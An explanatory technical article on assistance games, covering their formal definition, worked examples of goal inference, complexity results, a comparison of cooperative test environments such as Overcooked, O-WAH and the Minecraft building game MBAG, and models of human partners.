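# Solving assistance games with deep reinforcement learning

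## The problem the assistant is trained to solve

An assistance game is a mathematical model of one party helping another. Its two players, a human and an assistant, share a single score, which depends on a goal that only the human knows at the start. For most of the model's history, researchers could solve these games only when there were few possible goals. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, has recently made it practical to solve much larger ones.

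In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a person build a house in the block-building computer game Minecraft. The person sees the plan for the house as a transparent blueprint laid over the landscape. The assistant, a program that moves around in the same landscape, sees the blocks and the person's moves but not the blueprint. In one example, the person outlines the foundation, the assistant starts breaking blocks inside the outline, and they finish the hole together. On their project page, Laidlaw and colleagues list this digging among the behaviors that emerged from training.

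The assistant could be useful here without knowing much, because almost any house with that outline needs the ground inside it cleared, whatever the walls and roof will look like. Placing decorations sensibly at the end of the job, however, requires a good idea of the plan. An assistant has to tell these situations apart as it works, with only the person's behavior as evidence.

### The definition

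The formal version has changed little since Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote it down. A game consists of:

- a set of states $S$. In the house-building game a state is the arrangement of blocks, together with where the players stand and what they carry.
- two sets of actions, $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the assistant (the R is for "robot"), which need not be the same.
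- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals. One goal is written $\theta$, and the literature also calls it the reward parameters. It can be any information that fixes what counts as success: a blueprint, or for a programming task a set of tests that the code should pass.
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the two players have acted.
- a shared reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the points that both players get for their actions in state $s$ when the goal is $\theta$.
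- a starting distribution over states and goals, which both players know.
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes late rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point earned ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 today.

The game starts with a state and a goal drawn at random. Both players see the state, but only the human sees the goal. At each step, the players act, collect the reward and move to the next state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have both players act at once, whereas Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, let the assistant see the human's action before it acts.

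A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The human's policy $\pi_H$ depends on the state and the goal. The assistant's policy $\pi_R$ cannot use the goal as an input, so it uses the whole history of states and actions so far, any part of which may hold a clue to the goal. This history excludes rewards because seeing them during play would reveal the goal to the assistant. An algorithm uses the rewards only during training, to adjust the assistant's policy.

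How well a pair of policies does is their joint expected return:

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the shared reward $R$ at the first step, $r_2$ the reward at the second, and so on up to the last step, $T$. The two policies play for $T$ steps from a randomly drawn goal and starting state, and the rewards are added up, each multiplied by a further factor of $\gamma$ for every step of delay. $J$ is the average of that sum over all possible goals, starting states and random choices. The formula includes no separate reward for the assistant learning or the human teaching, but both can still be worth doing because an assistant with a better idea of the goal gets more reward for the pair.

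The definition assumes that the human knows what she wants. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a person who is still trying options to learn which are rewarding, and pointed out that methods that infer preferences from choices can fail in that case.

### Best response to a fixed human

Laidlaw and colleagues hold the human's policy fixed and look for the assistant policy that gives the highest $J$ with it, which is the best response to that human policy. This is a narrower problem than finding the best pair of policies for the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe that pair as the most the two players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw the goal, and they concede that nobody can program a person to follow her half of it.

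If the human follows a fixed policy, the two-player game becomes a single-player problem in which the assistant treats the human as a part of the environment that reacts to its actions. If the assistant knew the human's goal, this problem would be a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a decision-maker who sees the full state and acts step by step for reward. Because the assistant doesn't know the goal, the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a collection of MDPs, one per goal, all with the same states. The assistant is in one of these MDPs but can't see which, so it has to choose actions that make sense across all the ones that are still plausible.

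Holding the human's policy fixed leaves out the ways a person might change her behavior to inform the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Counting only her own output, she should make two staples, for 1.02 points. But a robot that sees two staples will go on to make 90 staples, worth 45.9 points to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make one of each, which gives up 0.02 points but lets the robot infer that she is nearly indifferent. A human policy that ignores the robot never gives up points to inform it, and the best response to such a policy is a robot that does not expect her to.

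Laidlaw and colleagues let the human's policy depend only on the state and the goal, and cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. The corollary in that paper is weaker, because its optimal pair of policies also depends on the assistant's current belief about the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also include that belief. A human whose policy ignores it cannot notice that the assistant has already understood the goal and stop explaining.

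### An example with two goals

In this field, a belief assigns a probability to each possible goal. Suppose the assistant gives two goals, A and B, a probability of 50% each. The human steps left with probability 0.8 if the goal is A and 0.3 if it is B, and otherwise steps right. The assistant can help once, toward either goal. Helping toward the human's goal earns +1, helping toward the other goal earns −1, and doing nothing earns 0.

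Before the human has moved, helping is a coin toss worth 0. Now she steps left. Bayes' rule weighs each goal by how well it predicted the step:

$$P(A \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

Helping toward A is now worth 0.727 − 0.273, or about +0.45. If she had stepped right, the belief in B would have risen to 0.78, and helping toward B would have been worth about +0.56. She steps left 55% of the time and right 45%, so watching one step and then helping earns 0.5 on average, compared with 0 for helping immediately.

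A second observation helps much less than the first. After two steps (assuming the same probabilities each time), the average rises only to 0.55, because a left followed by a right leaves the assistant about as uncertain as when it began. With a discount factor below about 0.91, the delay outweighs the benefit of the extra information. A real assistant also usually has many chances to help, and it misses one with every step it spends watching.

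Fern and colleagues saw this drawback of waiting in a study with people. In a simulated kitchen with eight possible recipes, 12 graduate students cooked with two versions of an assistant. One tended to wait until its belief strongly favored a single dish, and it cut the students' actions by 54%. The other stepped in sooner and cut them by 64%. The versions also estimated the value of an action differently, so the gap may not be due to waiting alone, but it suggests that an assistant can be too careful.

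### From two goals to many

An exact solution must give the best action for every belief the assistant might hold. A belief over $n$ goals is a list of $n$ probabilities, so each extra goal adds a dimension to the space of beliefs. Even if the assistant plans only from its current belief, the number of possible sequences of human and assistant actions grows exponentially with the length of the task, and each sequence can lead to a different belief.

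Theoretical results support this, though less strongly than people sometimes suggest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a POMDP with $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|\Theta|$ the number of goals. This is exponentially easier than the general problem of two cooperating players with private information, but still too hard to solve for large games. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the assistant's policy alone is PSPACE-complete, even when the human's policy is fixed and the world itself has no randomness. No efficient algorithm is known for PSPACE-complete problems. But the proof uses games that Fern and colleagues themselves call pathological, because the human's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, whereas people building houses reveal a good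 deal about what they want.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a simplified version in which each round is a single exchange: the human sees a goal and acts, and the assistant replies. With ten actions per player, there are $10^{12}$ possible pairs of policies for two goals, and each added goal multiplies the count by ten, giving $10^{20}$ for ten goals. The paper presents efficient learning algorithms that in the long run achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the best pair's reward. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, and most theorists believe they are not. These results concern choosing both policies together. If the human's policy is fixed, a single exchange is easy to solve, because the assistant can work out its belief after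 each possible human action and pick the best reply, as in the example with A and B. The problem becomes hard again when there is a long sequence of exchanges.

The early work stayed small for these reasons. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced the hidden-goal MDP, which treats the human as part of the environment, and the 2014 journal paper developed it further. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player with her own reasons to teach, and called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from what they do. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the games that followed had around ten or fewer possible goals and took place on small two-dimensional grids, with tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

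That count leaves out one of Fern and colleagues' experiments, in which an assistant guessed which of 226 folders a computer user wanted. They tested it with simulated users on 810 recorded requests to open or save a file. The assistant estimated how good each suggestion would be for each folder separately, then averaged the estimates, weighting each by the folder's probability. This approach works for 226 goals, and a faster computer could handle many more, but it is infeasible in the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG), the setting of the foundation scene, where the number of possible houses is on the order of $10^{400}$.

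### The learning methods

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to do well in the situations it encounters, instead of finding the exact solution, in the hope that it will also do well in similar ones. The network usually represents a policy, a value function (an estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation), or both. In an assistance game the network is often recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one step to the next, so it can use earlier clues without rereading the whole history.

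Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common way to train such a network. It plays many games with the current policy, then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely, keeping each change small. PPO does not plan ahead, whereas Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) simulates many sequences of actions from the current situation, focusing on the most promising ones. AssistanceZero, the algorithm used to create the digging assistant, uses this kind of search to train its network.

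Other methods start from examples of what people do. Behavior cloning uses supervised learning on recordings of people to predict what action a person would take in a given situation, so it is a natural way to build an artificial human. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same idea to the assistant, by taking a model already trained on a large body of data and training it further to imitate examples of good assistance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collects people's ratings of a model's outputs and trains the model to produce highly rated outputs. Many of today's chatbots are trained with SFT followed by RLHF. RLHF scores the assistant by a rater's opinion of its output, which can be wrong, whereas an assistance game scores it by the person's actual goal.

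### Two difficulties

Uncertainty about the goal makes good decisions hard to learn as well as hard to compute. In the two-goal example, helping toward A after a left step is the right decision, but 27% of the time it earns −1. A training algorithm that learns only from rewards therefore gets conflicting evidence about whether the action is good. In a long building task, the human's actions also change the shared score, which makes it even harder to tell what the assistant contributed.

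The other difficulty is having a human model good enough to train with. Training takes far more games than any person would play, so a program has to play the human's part, and everything the assistant concludes about goals depends on how that program behaves. The 0.73 in the example came entirely from the assumed 0.8 and 0.3. If a real person has those habits the other way round, perhaps because she likes to fetch materials from the far side first, the assistant still updates its belief correctly according to its model of her. But it now loses half a point per game on average, when it expected to gain half a point and would have done better by doing nothing.

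Even a smaller error in the human model can cause harm. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a person and a robot building one of two four-block Tetris shapes, starting from two stacked blocks. For the first shape, the next block must go at the side. The second shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the first shape, to which the robot assigns a probability of 0.3, and she places her block at the side. A robot that assumes she ignores how it will interpret her moves expects that she would do the same half the time if she wanted the second shape. It raises the probability of the first shape only to 0.46, so it finishes the second. Placing her block on top would not have helped her either. A robot that expects her to choose informative moves would instead conclude that she wants the first shape, because someone who wanted the second would have placed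 the block on top. Which robot is right depends on how people actually build.

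## Choosing a test environment: kitchens, block building and simulated homes

The test environment limits what an assistant can learn. In a kitchen where both cooks know the recipe, an assistant can learn to coordinate with another person, but it can't learn to find out what that person wants, because it already knows.

Laidlaw and colleagues designed MBAG with three aims, which are also useful for judging other environments. One was to have a large, structured set of goals, since human preferences have structure elsewhere too. With a small set, the assistant could consider each goal separately, as in most of the early work. Structure matters because it lets the assistant learn about many parts of the goal from a single clue. If each block of a house were random and independent of the others, watching a person lay the first hundred would give no hint about the next one, and the assistant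 couldn't help. In a real house, a row of three stone blocks probably continues with a fourth.

They also wanted the assistant to be able to help in ways that need different amounts of knowledge about the goal, from laying the foundation to placing the last decorations. Otherwise, the assistant would be useless until it knew the whole plan, and it would never have to decide when to act while still unsure of the goal.

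The remaining aim was a simulation fast enough for a university lab. With the settings Laidlaw and colleagues list, their assistant trains for 500 rounds, each with 64 steps in 256 parallel games, or about 8 million steps in total. At one step per second, a person would need to play for 95 days without a break to provide that much practice.

Two more requirements follow from the purpose of an assistance game. First, the human must know the goal and the assistant must not, a requirement that some of the most popular environments fail. Second, real people must be able to play the human's role, since otherwise a test only shows how well one program helps another.

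### Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the most popular of these worlds, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small grid of tiles. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving area, which earns both of them 20 points. They keep making soups for 400 steps, and their score is the total. Each cook has six actions: moving in four directions, doing nothing, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook. For example, a cook who interacts with a counter while holding an onion puts the onion down.

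The game has five kitchen layouts, each with its own difficulty:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to serve.
- Coordination Ring makes them travel between opposite corners without blocking each other.
- In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone.
- In Counter Circuit, the cooks do best if they pass onions over a counter instead of carrying them around it, which is not the obvious thing to do.

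Both players know the recipe and the score, so $\Theta$ has a single member and the assistant doesn't need to infer its partner's goal. It is uncertain about what its partner will do next. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a person stands near a finished soup and a stack of dishes, while the assistant faces a pot that still needs an onion. The fastest plan is for the person to fetch the onion and the assistant to serve the soup, but the person seems about to pick up a dish and serve it herself. An assistant that expects her to follow the fastest plan also heads for a dish, so nobody fetches the onion even though both players want the same thing.

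Overcooked is a reasonable test of how well an agent adapts to a partner. Carroll and colleagues used it to show that agents trained only with copies of themselves adapt badly. They also built a web interface so that people could play.

Even as a test of adaptation, though, Overcooked may be easier than it looks. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately and then paired them with each other. In the Forced Coordination layout, these mixed pairs scored 61 points less than agents paired with copies of themselves. The loss shrank to 8 points when training games started from a wider variety of situations, including ones that mixed pairs had reached. They conclude that most failures come from agents meeting unfamiliar arrangements of onions and dishes, rather than from conflicting ways of working together. Their claim that this training nearly closes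 the gap in every layout is too strong, since a loss of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring (down from 118). Still, a good Overcooked score may owe more to broad practice than to understanding the partner.

Their new version of the game can give one cook information that the others lack. Kitchens can stock several ingredients, and each game starts with a random recipe of three ingredients. A block in the kitchen displays the recipe, but a cook sees only the tiles within a set distance, so a designer can place the block where only one cook can read it. The game can also draw a new recipe after each successful delivery, deduct points for a wrong dish, and start the cooks in random positions.

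Gessler and colleagues provide three kinds of layout in which one cook knows the recipe and the other has to learn it. In the Demo Cook layouts, the informed cook can signal the recipe only through the ingredients she puts in the pot. This is a small assistance game, with the recipe as the hidden goal. The Grounded Coordination layouts add a button that shows the recipe for a while but deducts points. In the Test-Time Protocol Formation layouts, the cooks find out after each delivery whether the dish was right. This departs from the definition of an assistance game, in which rewards are hidden from the assistant during play.

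Three ingredients allow only ten possible recipes, so there are no more goals than in the early assistance games. Gessler and colleagues also tested their agents only with other trained agents, as a less expensive substitute for people.

### Watch-And-Help and its online version

Simulated homes offer more goals, because there are many objects to put in many places. *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) extended a household simulator called VirtualHome so that two characters could act in it at once. Alice plays the human and has a task, such as setting the table, and Bob plays the assistant.

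A goal is a list of object placements with a count for each. For example, the simulator stores the goal of having two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table as "ON(plate, dinnertable):2" and "ON(wineglass, dinnertable):1". Any two plates will do. Each goal has between two and eight placements, drawn from 30 types that cover five household activities. An assistant can use this structure, since somebody who has just put two plates on the table may well want forks there too.

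Bob first watches a recording of Alice completing a task once. The two of them then do the same task together in a different apartment, so Bob can't rely on the layout from the recording. Alice and Bob each see only the objects in their own field of view.

The recording removes most of the uncertainty that makes an assistance game hard. When Puig and colleagues gave their goal-recognition model the list of Alice's actions, it identified the placements with a precision and recall of 0.99, so it almost never added a wrong placement or missed a right one. With this information, Bob is almost certain of the goal when he starts helping, and he never has to choose between watching longer and helping now. The goal still matters, however, in a way it cannot in the original Overcooked. When Puig and colleagues gave Bob a random goal, he kept undoing Alice's work, and their goals clashed in 40% of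 the games.

Alice is a planning program. At each step it updates its estimate of where things are, makes a new plan using MCTS and carries out the first action. Puig and colleagues chose this over a program that imitates people because they thought imitation would be unreliable in a home where much is out of sight. People rated how realistic Alice's movements looked, and the ratings did not differ significantly from those for real players. This is some evidence of realism, but Alice could still make different decisions from a person, and an assistant draws its conclusions from those decisions. A real person can also take control of Alice.

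Success means reaching the goal within 250 steps. The more informative measure is the speedup:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{L_{\text{alone}}}{L_{\text{together}}} - 1$$

Here $L_{\text{alone}}$ is the number of steps Alice takes alone and $L_{\text{together}}$ is the number she and Bob take together. If she needs 120 steps alone and they need 60 together, the speedup is 1. An assistant that doesn't help scores 0, and one that slows her down scores less than 0.

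Two years later, largely the same team introduced Online Watch-And-Help (O-WAH) in *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023), which removes the recording. The assistant first sees Alice at work when it is already supposed to be helping her, so it has to infer her goal from her actions so far and revise the inference as she continues. The measure is again speedup, with a limit of 250 steps, and the tests use two apartments that the assistant did not see in training.

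Puig and colleagues define the goals by simple rules, which allow 661 goals in total. To load the dishwasher, Alice puts away between three and seven items from four kinds (forks, plates, water glasses and wine glasses). There are 20 ways to choose three items, 35 to choose four, 56 to choose five, 84 to choose six and 120 to choose seven, which makes 315. Stocking the fridge follows the same rule with four kinds of food, so it also has 315 variants. Setting the table has 12 variants, preparing a meal has 18, and getting snacks has one.

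That is about three times the number of folders in Fern and colleagues' experiment. According to Puig and colleagues, it is also 10 to 100 times the number in earlier work on this kind of assistance. A program can still list all 661, but planning for each of them at every step would be slow.

In O-WAH, the assistant can be useful with only partial knowledge of Alice's goal. It can still help if it is unsure how many objects she needs, which ones, or where they should go. For example, if it knows that she needs plates but not which table they are for, it can fetch two plates and hand them to her. The assistant can also save Alice a lot of time. When Puig and colleagues told an assistant the true goal, it achieved a speedup of 1.29, meaning that the pair worked more than twice as fast as Alice alone.

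The online version is easier than the original in one respect, because Puig and colleagues assume that both characters can see the state of the whole home, so only the goal is hidden. *MindZero* (2026) also uses O-WAH as its household test but describes the setting as partially observable. Speedups reported in the two papers may therefore come from different versions of the task and not be directly comparable.

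Other projects change how much the assistant has to infer. In the VirtualHome test of *GOMA* (2024), the simulated person asks for help by stating some of the placements in her goal and answers questions about the rest, so the assistant is initially told only part of the goal, as in most real requests. In *Smart Help* (2024), the assistant has to infer both the goal and what the person is able to do, whereas in Watch-And-Help and O-WAH the two characters have the same abilities. This matters for one of the main uses of a home robot, helping people who can't do some tasks themselves, because someone who can't reach the top shelf needs different help from someone who hasn't got to it yet.

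### Habitat 3.0 and PARTNR

Meta's AI research lab built two larger household platforms, neither of which is designed around a hidden goal. In *Habitat 3.0*, Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) focused on making the simulated person physically realistic and the simulation fast. The virtual people have jointed skeletons and a range of body shapes, and can walk and reach for things. With 16 copies of the environment on one graphics processor, the simulator produces about 1,190 frames per second for a robot and a person together.

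Habitat 3.0 has two tasks. In Social Navigation, a robot has to find a person in an unfamiliar home and follow her at a safe distance. Its objective doesn't depend on what she is trying to do. In Social Rearrangement, the robot and the person move objects to target locations. Puig and colleagues describe this as a common goal, and they emphasize the difficulty of dividing the work and keeping the two from getting in each other's way.

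The platform supports human participation well. People can control the simulated person with a mouse and keyboard or a virtual reality headset. Puig and colleagues also found that tests with the automated person gave some indication of how different robots would rank with real people. Researchers who can run only a few human trials need evidence like this that their simulated person is a fair substitute.

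*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) uses the same simulator for 100,000 tasks in 60 houses. Each task is an instruction in plain English, such as "Let's move all dirty plates to the sink." Some tasks can be done in any way, while others require objects to be next to each other, steps to happen in a certain order, or actions that only the person can perform, such as washing dishes.

A language model wrote the tasks, and the simulator rejected those that a house could not support, such as clearing the living room in a house without one. Chang and colleagues had to discard or edit about 90% of the first attempts. They corrected 1,000 tasks by hand and had the model adapt these to other houses, after which only about 10% needed attention. For each task, the model also wrote a program that checks what share of the required conditions the pair have met. The pair succeed if they meet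 all of them.

PARTNR has many tasks, but it is less suited to studying assistance because the robot knows the instruction from the start. The wording can still be slightly ambiguous. For instance, "the shelf" might refer to either of two shelves, but the checking program then accepts both, so the robot doesn't need to work out which one the speaker meant.

PARTNR is still a demanding benchmark. In late 2024, people working with a robot guided by a language model needed about 10% more steps than people working alone, even though the robot knew the task. Coordination can evidently fail even when the robot knows the goal, so a low score in a home simulator is weak evidence about an assistant's ability to infer goals. Hiding the instruction from the robot would turn PARTNR into an assistance game with very many possible goals, but the simulated person's actions would then have to reveal the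 goal.

### From CraftAssist and IGLU to MBAG

Minecraft has some advantages over a simulated home as a test environment. Its world is made of cubes on a grid, so a program can represent it exactly, and players already use it to build things they design themselves.

Researchers had studied helpers in Minecraft before MBAG. In 2019, Gray and colleagues released CraftAssist, a framework for agents that converse with the player. IGLU ("interactive grounded language understanding") was a 2021 competition that led to its own fast block world, where agents learn to build from instructions in ordinary language. In both, people convey the goal largely in words. MBAG uses the houses from CraftAssist but leaves out the conversation. When Laidlaw and colleagues recorded people building together in MBAG, the players could watch each other's actions but had no other way to communicate.

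The houses come from a study in which Gray and colleagues asked people to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues require a gap of one block on every side, so a house can measure at most 9 × 8 × 8 in their grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. They scale down houses of up to twice that size to fit. They keep the training houses separate from the test houses so an assistant cannot do well by memorizing the training houses.

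Each cell holds one of ten block types, one of which is air. A house can occupy 576 cells, which allows $10^{576}$ arrangements, most of which wouldn't look like houses. The smaller figure of about $10^{400}$ possible goals is the number of houses the assistant has to allow for. It sees far fewer in training because the dataset is limited, so the environment tests whether it has learned what houses generally have in common.

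A player can do nothing, move one cell in any of six directions, break a block, or place one. Placing any of ten block types in any of 1,100 cells gives 11,000 possible actions, breaking adds 1,100, and moving or doing nothing adds seven, for a total of 12,107. Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000, which would make sense if they include handing a block to the other player, since that adds another 11,000. That action belongs to a second version of the game, in which players have to collect their materials. Most actions are impossible at any given moment, because a player can only reach nearby cells and can't break air.

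In their experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues gave the players unlimited blocks. This makes the assistant's job harder, because it can't help by gathering materials, which would be useful whatever the house looks like.

The assistant sees the whole grid, including who last changed each cell, so only the plan and the human's intentions are hidden from it. A game lasts until the house is complete or 1,500 steps have passed. Laidlaw and colleagues report the share of the house that the pair completed, the share that the assistant built, and the number of blocks the human placed or broke. An assistant succeeds if the human uses fewer actions than they would without help and the house is at least as complete.

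Minecraft is slow, so Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a simulator that runs about 100 times faster. It can also connect to a running copy of Minecraft and translate actions in both directions, which lets a person play the ordinary game with an assistant trained only in the simulator.

### The environments side by side

The table compares the seven environments on the points that decide whether they can serve as assistance games.

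| Environment | Is the goal hidden from the assistant? | Number of goals | What the assistant sees | Who plays the human | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | No | 1 recipe, in 5 kitchens | Everything | A program that imitates people, or a person | Points for soups served in 400 steps |
| OvercookedV2 | Yes, in layouts where only one cook sees the recipe | A short list of recipes | Nearby tiles | Another trained agent | Points for correct dishes |
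| Watch-And-Help | Yes, but the assistant first watches the whole task | Sets of 2–8 placements from 30 types | Objects in view | A planning program, or a person | Success within 250 steps; speedup |
| O-WAH | Yes | 661 | Everything except the goal | A planning program, or a person | Speedup |
| Habitat 3.0 | No: the tasks are following a person and dividing shared work | Many arrangements of objects | Part of the home, when looking for a person | An automated figure, or a person | Safe following; efficiency compared with a person alone |
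| PARTNR | No: the robot gets an instruction | 100,000 instructions | Part of the home or all of it | An automated partner, or a person | Share of conditions met; success |
| MBAG | Yes | About $10^{400}$ | Everything except the plan | A trained human model, or a person in Minecraft | House completed; human actions saved |

O-WAH and MBAG come closest to meeting all the requirements. O-WAH has more familiar tasks, and its goals resemble things people want from a robot. MBAG has too many possible goals for any program to search one by one, which is the problem deep reinforcement learning is supposed to solve. MBAG is therefore the better test of deep reinforcement learning, as long as one allows for its lenient scoring.

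### What a misplaced block costs

MBAG's reward depends on the edit distance $d(s, \theta)$, the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current state $s$ into the planned house $\theta$. The players earn the amount by which this distance falls:

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

where $s'$ is the state after both have acted. Placing a block where it belongs shortens the distance by one and earns +1. Placing a block where the plan has only air lengthens it by one and earns −1. (Laidlaw and colleagues print the difference the other way round, as $d(s', \theta) - d(s, \theta)$. That would penalize correct actions, and contradicts their own statement that these earn +1.)

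Removing a misplaced block is itself a correct action, so it earns the point back. Without a discount factor, the rewards for a whole game would simply add up to the starting distance minus the final one, and any number of mistakes would cost nothing so long as someone fixed them before the end. The discount makes a mistake cost something, because the refund arrives later than the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.95$. If the assistant places a wrong block and someone removes it at the next step, the total is

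$$-1 + 0.95 \times 1 = -0.05$$

If the block stays for $k$ steps, the penalty is $1 - 0.95^k$. This is 0.40 after ten steps and about 0.95 after sixty, which is nearly as bad as never removing it.

Such small penalties make guessing worthwhile. Suppose a block is right with probability $p$ and will be removed at once if it is wrong. Placing it earns $p - 0.05(1 - p)$ on average, which is positive whenever $p$ is above about 5%. If the mistake would stand for ten steps, the assistant needs to be about 29% sure, and if it would be permanent, more than 50%, as in the earlier example with goals A and B. These figures leave out the value of whatever else the assistant could have done with its turn, and the assistant still has to learn during training that mistakes are fixable. But they show how strongly the scoring favors trying things and watching how the person responds. Since MBAG has no chat,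 placing a doubtful block is also the closest the assistant can come to asking a question.

The pair get the same reward whoever removes a misplaced block. If the person removes one that the assistant placed, they get their point back, with no penalty for her effort. She does lose a turn, which delays her next blocks by a step and reduces their value by about 5%. Laidlaw and colleagues also report the number of human actions, including her repairs, so their evaluation counts extra work for the person that the training reward mostly leaves out.

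MBAG is therefore a poor test of how an assistant would behave where mistakes have serious consequences. An assistant that sends an email to the wrong person or saws a board too short can't undo the mistake at the next step. It should often wait or ask in such cases, but training in MBAG gives it little reason to learn to do either. MBAG also can't be used to study mistakes that go unnoticed while the damage spreads, because a wrong block doesn't harm the blocks around it.

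Mistakes in the household environments can also mostly be undone, since a character can pick up a misplaced plate and carry it back in a few steps. In OvercookedV2, a dish leaves the game once a cook delivers it, so a wrong delivery can't be undone, and the designer can set a penalty for it. But its assistant has only a handful of recipes to choose between. None of these environments combines a very large space of hidden goals with mistakes that cannot be undone.

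## Building a model of the human partner

An assistant with an incorrect human model can update its belief correctly and still infer the wrong goal. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in a small grid world, where one reward is close to a person and another is farther away. She looks only a few steps ahead, so she sees only the close reward and walks to it. A robot that assumes she plans the whole route concludes that the far reward can't be much better, because otherwise she would have gone there. In the paper's experiments, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the robot's inferences much more than the irrationality itself did.

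No model of human behavior is perfect, so it matters how much errors in the model affect the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that in the worst case a tiny error in the model can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so improving the model should make the inferred reward more accurate.

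The model also takes the human's place during training, so the assistant adapts to the model's speed, habits and reactions. The three main ways to build the model are to derive its behavior from the goal, to learn it from recordings of people, and to combine the two.

### Deriving behavior from the goal

Reward-based models assume that people mostly do what earns reward, with some random mistakes. The standard version is Boltzmann rationality. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions. The probability that a person with goal $\theta$ follows it is

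$$p(\tau \mid \theta) \propto \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t; \theta)\right)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how rational the person is. At $\beta = 0$ every trajectory is equally likely, and at a very high $\beta$ she almost always takes the best one. A researcher who knows the reward function can compute this model without any recordings of people.

The model predicts habitual behavior poorly. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. To put numbers on this, suppose these are the only routes, $\beta = 1$, and B's total reward is 2 points higher. The model then gives B a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 88%. It gives the same probability on the fifth day, despite the four days on route A, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the others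 once the goal is known.

An assistant that is unsure of the goal makes a worse mistake. Suppose it allows a 1% chance that she is going to a café on route A, which would make A the better route by the same 2 points. Each walk along route A multiplies the odds that she is going to the café by $e^2$, about 7.4. After four days the assistant is 97% sure that she is going to the café, though she takes route A only out of habit.

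Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy is to apply the formula to whole policies:

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\left(\beta J(\pi)\right)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$. A single policy covers every day's choice, so a person who took route A yesterday probably has a policy that favors route A, and the model now predicts that she will take it again. To represent such a large set of policies, Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that receives the state and a list of random numbers. Each list produces a different simulated person with consistent habits. Training rewards the network for making these people successful and varied.

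In recordings of people playing three Overcooked layouts, ordinary Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The Boltzmann policy distribution, given less than three minutes of the current player's actions, did almost as well as a model trained on many recordings of other players.

It also made a better training partner than the ordinary Boltzmann model in all three layouts, though Laidlaw and Dragan measured this with a simulated person. Surprisingly, assistants that could remember the person's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't, so recognizing a habit evidently doesn't guarantee that an assistant will learn to use it.

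### Copying recorded people

Behavior cloning trains a network on recordings of people's actions, without assuming that people are rational. The network is given a recorded situation and outputs a probability for every possible action, and training raises the probability of the action the person took. In an assistance game, the situation includes the goal, which the recorded person could see.

The usual measure of success is cross entropy. For each recorded action, take the probability $p$ that the model gave it and compute $-\ln p$, then average the results. Suppose a person takes three actions, and a cautious model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Its cross entropy is

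$$\frac{0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69}{3} \approx 0.92$$

A confident model gave the person's three actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001. It predicted the first two well, but its cross entropy is $(0.11 + 0.11 + 6.91)/3 \approx 2.37$, which is higher, and therefore worse, than the cautious model's. Cross entropy heavily penalizes a model for treating something a person did as almost impossible.

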